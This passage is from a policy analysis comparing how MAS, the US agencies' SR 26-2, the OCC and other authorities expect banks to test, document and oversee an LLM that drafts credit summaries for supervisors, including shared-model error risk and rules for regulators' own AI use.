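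One component covers human controls, including both a human in the loop and a human on the loop, who monitors the system as it runs and can intervene. The bank's officer, who signs every page, is in the loop. If the bank let the model send the summaries directly and the officer checked one in ten, the officer would be on the loop, and nine in ten omissions would reach the supervisor unseen. The OCC lists this component under both control and oversight. An examiner would learn more from how long officers spend on each page than from the bank's description of the process.

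The OCC and MAS disagree about risk appetite. The OCC tells examiners not to treat super intelligence as a separate category of risk, and banks do not need a separate risk appetite for it. MAS expects boards to set a clear risk appetite as part of their oversight of AI. The OCC's approach avoids a separate AI department that duplicates the work of the credit and compliance units. But a board that never discusses AI as such may not notice that credit, compliance and customer service all depend on the same model.

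### Testing, suppliers, records and responsibility

| | MAS guidelines | SR 26-2 (not for LLMs) | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Controls over the whole life of a system, by October 2028 | As rigorous as the model's complexity and materiality require, with validation generally before first use | Testing and monitoring, with more independent validation where consequences are greater |
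| Suppliers | The firm answers for AI that others develop, operate or provide | The bank validates and monitors bought-in models | Part of the evidence that controls work |
| Records | An inventory of AI uses (2025 proposal) | An inventory and adequate documentation | Documentation that allows an audit |
| Responsibility | Board and senior management | Clearly defined roles, with no mention of the board | A clear answer to who monitors and who is accountable |

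The SR 26-2 column is the most detailed in practice, and a sensible bank would follow it even though it is the only one that doesn't apply to the bank's tool.

On testing, the bank might have experienced officers write their own list of the main risks for a sample of borrowers and then look for those risks in the model's drafts. Suppose that they check 60 drafts and find no serious omission. The true omission rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

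(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

which is about 4.9%. At a higher rate, 60 clean drafts in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. If the bank sends 200 summaries a year, the test is consistent with nearly ten serious omissions. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean drafts, and the count would start again whenever the supplier changed the model. Nothing in the announced expectations of MAS, in SR 26-2 or in the OCC's general principle sets an acceptable rate, so the bank has to choose one and defend it.

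The choice of files matters as much as their number. To avoid look-ahead bias, the bank should test the tool on recent files about unlisted borrowers, not on old files about listed companies whose collapse was in the news.

The texts agree most about suppliers. In Singapore, a bank is accountable for AI "developed, operated or provided by third parties", according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The US agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that a supplier may refuse to hand over code, data or methods, but they still expect the bank to understand how the model was designed and how well it performs. This is only partly possible for an LLM, because the bank cannot inspect the training data and so has to rely on its own tests. A contract that gives the bank notice of every change to the model would be more useful than a long technical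 description.

In the bank's records, the entry for the tool should state that its output goes to the supervisor, since this is what makes the tool important. An entry that says only "LLM, credit department" would not be enough. The bank should also keep the model's draft of each summary with the signed version. Comparing the two shows which errors the officers caught, though not the ones they missed.

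In the United States, a bank's responsibility rests on statute as well as guidance. A national bank that submits a false or misleading required report can be fined even if the error was inadvertent. The lowest level of fines is reserved for banks with procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors, and the bank has to prove that the mistake was inadvertent. A bank that could produce its test results would be in a much better position than one that had relied on the supplier's marketing claims. The framework's "could" and "may" therefore understate the risk to the bank.

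### Guidance elsewhere

| Text | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Applies since January 2025 | Binding law |
| EU AI Act | 2024, with duties that start in stages | Binding law |
| ECB guide to internal models | Revised in July 2025 | The ECB's reading of binding capital rules |
| Bank of England's model risk principles | In force since May 2024 | Supervisory expectations |
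| HKMA circular on generative AI and customers | August 2024 | Supervisory expectations |
| FSB guidance on adopting AI | Final version in October 2026 | None of its own |
| Reserve Bank of India committee's report on AI | August 2025 | Recommendations |

Whether a bank's drafting tool counts as a model depends on where the bank is. The Bank of England's definition includes methods whose output is qualitative, so the tool can count as a model in London but not in New York. However, the Bank of England's principles apply in full only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital using their own models. The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide on models for calculating capital, but a tool that writes summaries would usually fall outside that guide.

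The two EU laws are binding but narrow in a different way. The AI Act puts strict duties on systems that score the creditworthiness of individuals, but not on those used for loans to companies, so the bank's tool for large borrowers would probably not face the strictest rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which deals with technology failures, would apply to the contract with the model's supplier, but it would not specify how the bank should check whether the summaries are accurate.

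In Hong Kong, the HKMA's circular on protecting customers who deal with generative AI includes a request that banks keep a person in the loop during the early stage of use. The Indian report, by an expert committee, makes 26 recommendations, which bind banks only if the central bank turns them into rules.

The FSB consulted on its guidance under the title *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority focused its *Response to Consultation* on AI agents, and the final guidance covers when such agents need a person's approval. The FSB has no power over banks, but national authorities tend to copy its practices, which could make requirements more similar for a bank that operates in several countries.

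### Errors that one bank cannot see

SR 26-2 advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that depend on one another or rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. This comes close to addressing correlated error, but the guidance concerns models within a single bank and excludes LLMs. The OCC notes that super intelligence can affect several kinds of risk at once, but says it does not intend to require banks to aggregate that risk.

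Even within one bank, an inventory that rates each tool separately can miss a risk the tools share. The credit department, the internal reviewers and the team that writes to the supervisor may all use the same LLM. The inventory could list three tools with modest ratings, even though one fault in the model could affect the loan decision, the review of that decision and the report about it.

No single bank can see the problem across the industry. If 20 of a supervisor's 30 banks draft their summaries with the same model and the supplier releases a version that writes more mildly, credit quality will seem to improve at 20 banks in the same quarter. A new model can cause the same false change of tone in a central bank's own index, but here the supervisor does not know that the model has changed. None of the four main expectations that MAS announced concerns errors shared between firms. The EU's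 resilience law provides for direct oversight of the most important technology suppliers, but this is meant to keep their services running and secure, and a service that runs without fault can still give every bank the same wrong answer.

Framing effects get even less attention. The clearest provision is in a November 2024 circular from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission. For high-risk uses of language models, such as investment advice, the Commission asks the firms it licenses to test how robust the output is to changes in the prompt. SR 26-2 includes comparing alternative assumptions as one possible test, which a bank could extend to wording, but again, SR 26-2 by its own terms does not apply to LLMs.

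The wording of prompts deserves more attention when a bank uses a language model to draft reports to its supervisor, because the bank has an interest in the result and could keep whichever prompt produces the mildest drafts. An examiner could ask for the discarded prompts or run a different prompt on a few files.

### Principles or binding rules

The best argument for principles over detailed rules is that technology changes faster than rules do. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years because it described what good testing achieves without prescribing particular tests. A rule written in 2023 might well have required banks to set a model's temperature to zero, but several newer models do not let users choose the temperature. Under principles, a ten-person fund manager can also avoid procedures designed for a global bank.

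MAS reported strong support for a proportionate, principles-based approach among respondents to its consultation, and ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, strongly supported the aims of the guidelines. This support is weak evidence that the approach works, because the respondents would have had to pay for stricter rules.

One argument for binding rules is fairness. Having experienced officers check 300 drafts is expensive, and a bank that does so competes with banks that check only 20. Vague expectations also leave the hard questions to judges, so banks will learn from court rulings what they should have done years earlier. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a very low base, because hardly anyone used the technology in 2021.

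The argument is stronger for errors that banks share because they use the same model. A bank has good reason to avoid mistakes that cost it money, so principles that rely on its own judgment can work well for those. It has much less reason to care whether other banks use the same model. Only the authority can see how many do, and only if it requires banks to report which models they use.

This suggests binding rules for reporting a few facts, but only principles for how to test the models' output. Supervisors could require banks to report, for each important use, which model and version they rely on, who supplies it and when it last changed. Such a rule would be short and would not become obsolete with the next model. EU financial firms already have to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, so this would add little work. How to test a summary for omissions is still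 an open question, and a detailed rule on it would probably keep banks using today's weak methods.

### Rules for the authority itself

None of the texts compared here binds the authority that issued it. MAS's guidelines apply to financial institutions, and SR 26-2 applies to banking organisations. The OCC's framework gives instructions to examiners, but they concern banks' AI. Guidance on central banks' own use of AI, such as the BIS's, is voluntary.

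General laws on public bodies go somewhat further. The EU's AI Act also applies to EU institutions that use AI, including the ECB. Its list of high-risk uses does not mention bank supervision, so most of the strict duties would not apply to a tool that screens prospectuses. In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 told federal agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses and to test those with serious effects on people or organisations. A model that helps an examiner choose which loans to inspect may count as one of these, depending on how much the final decision relies on it.

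The OCC says it is committed to giving the banks it supervises "a model of best practices". It discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of super intelligence and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. It does not identify the system or the passages the system helped to write. This hardly matters for a general framework. But if an examiner used a model to check the example bank's summaries, the bank would have to document its drafting tool under all six pillars, while the framework would not require the examiner to record which model checked the summaries or whether the same model wrote them.
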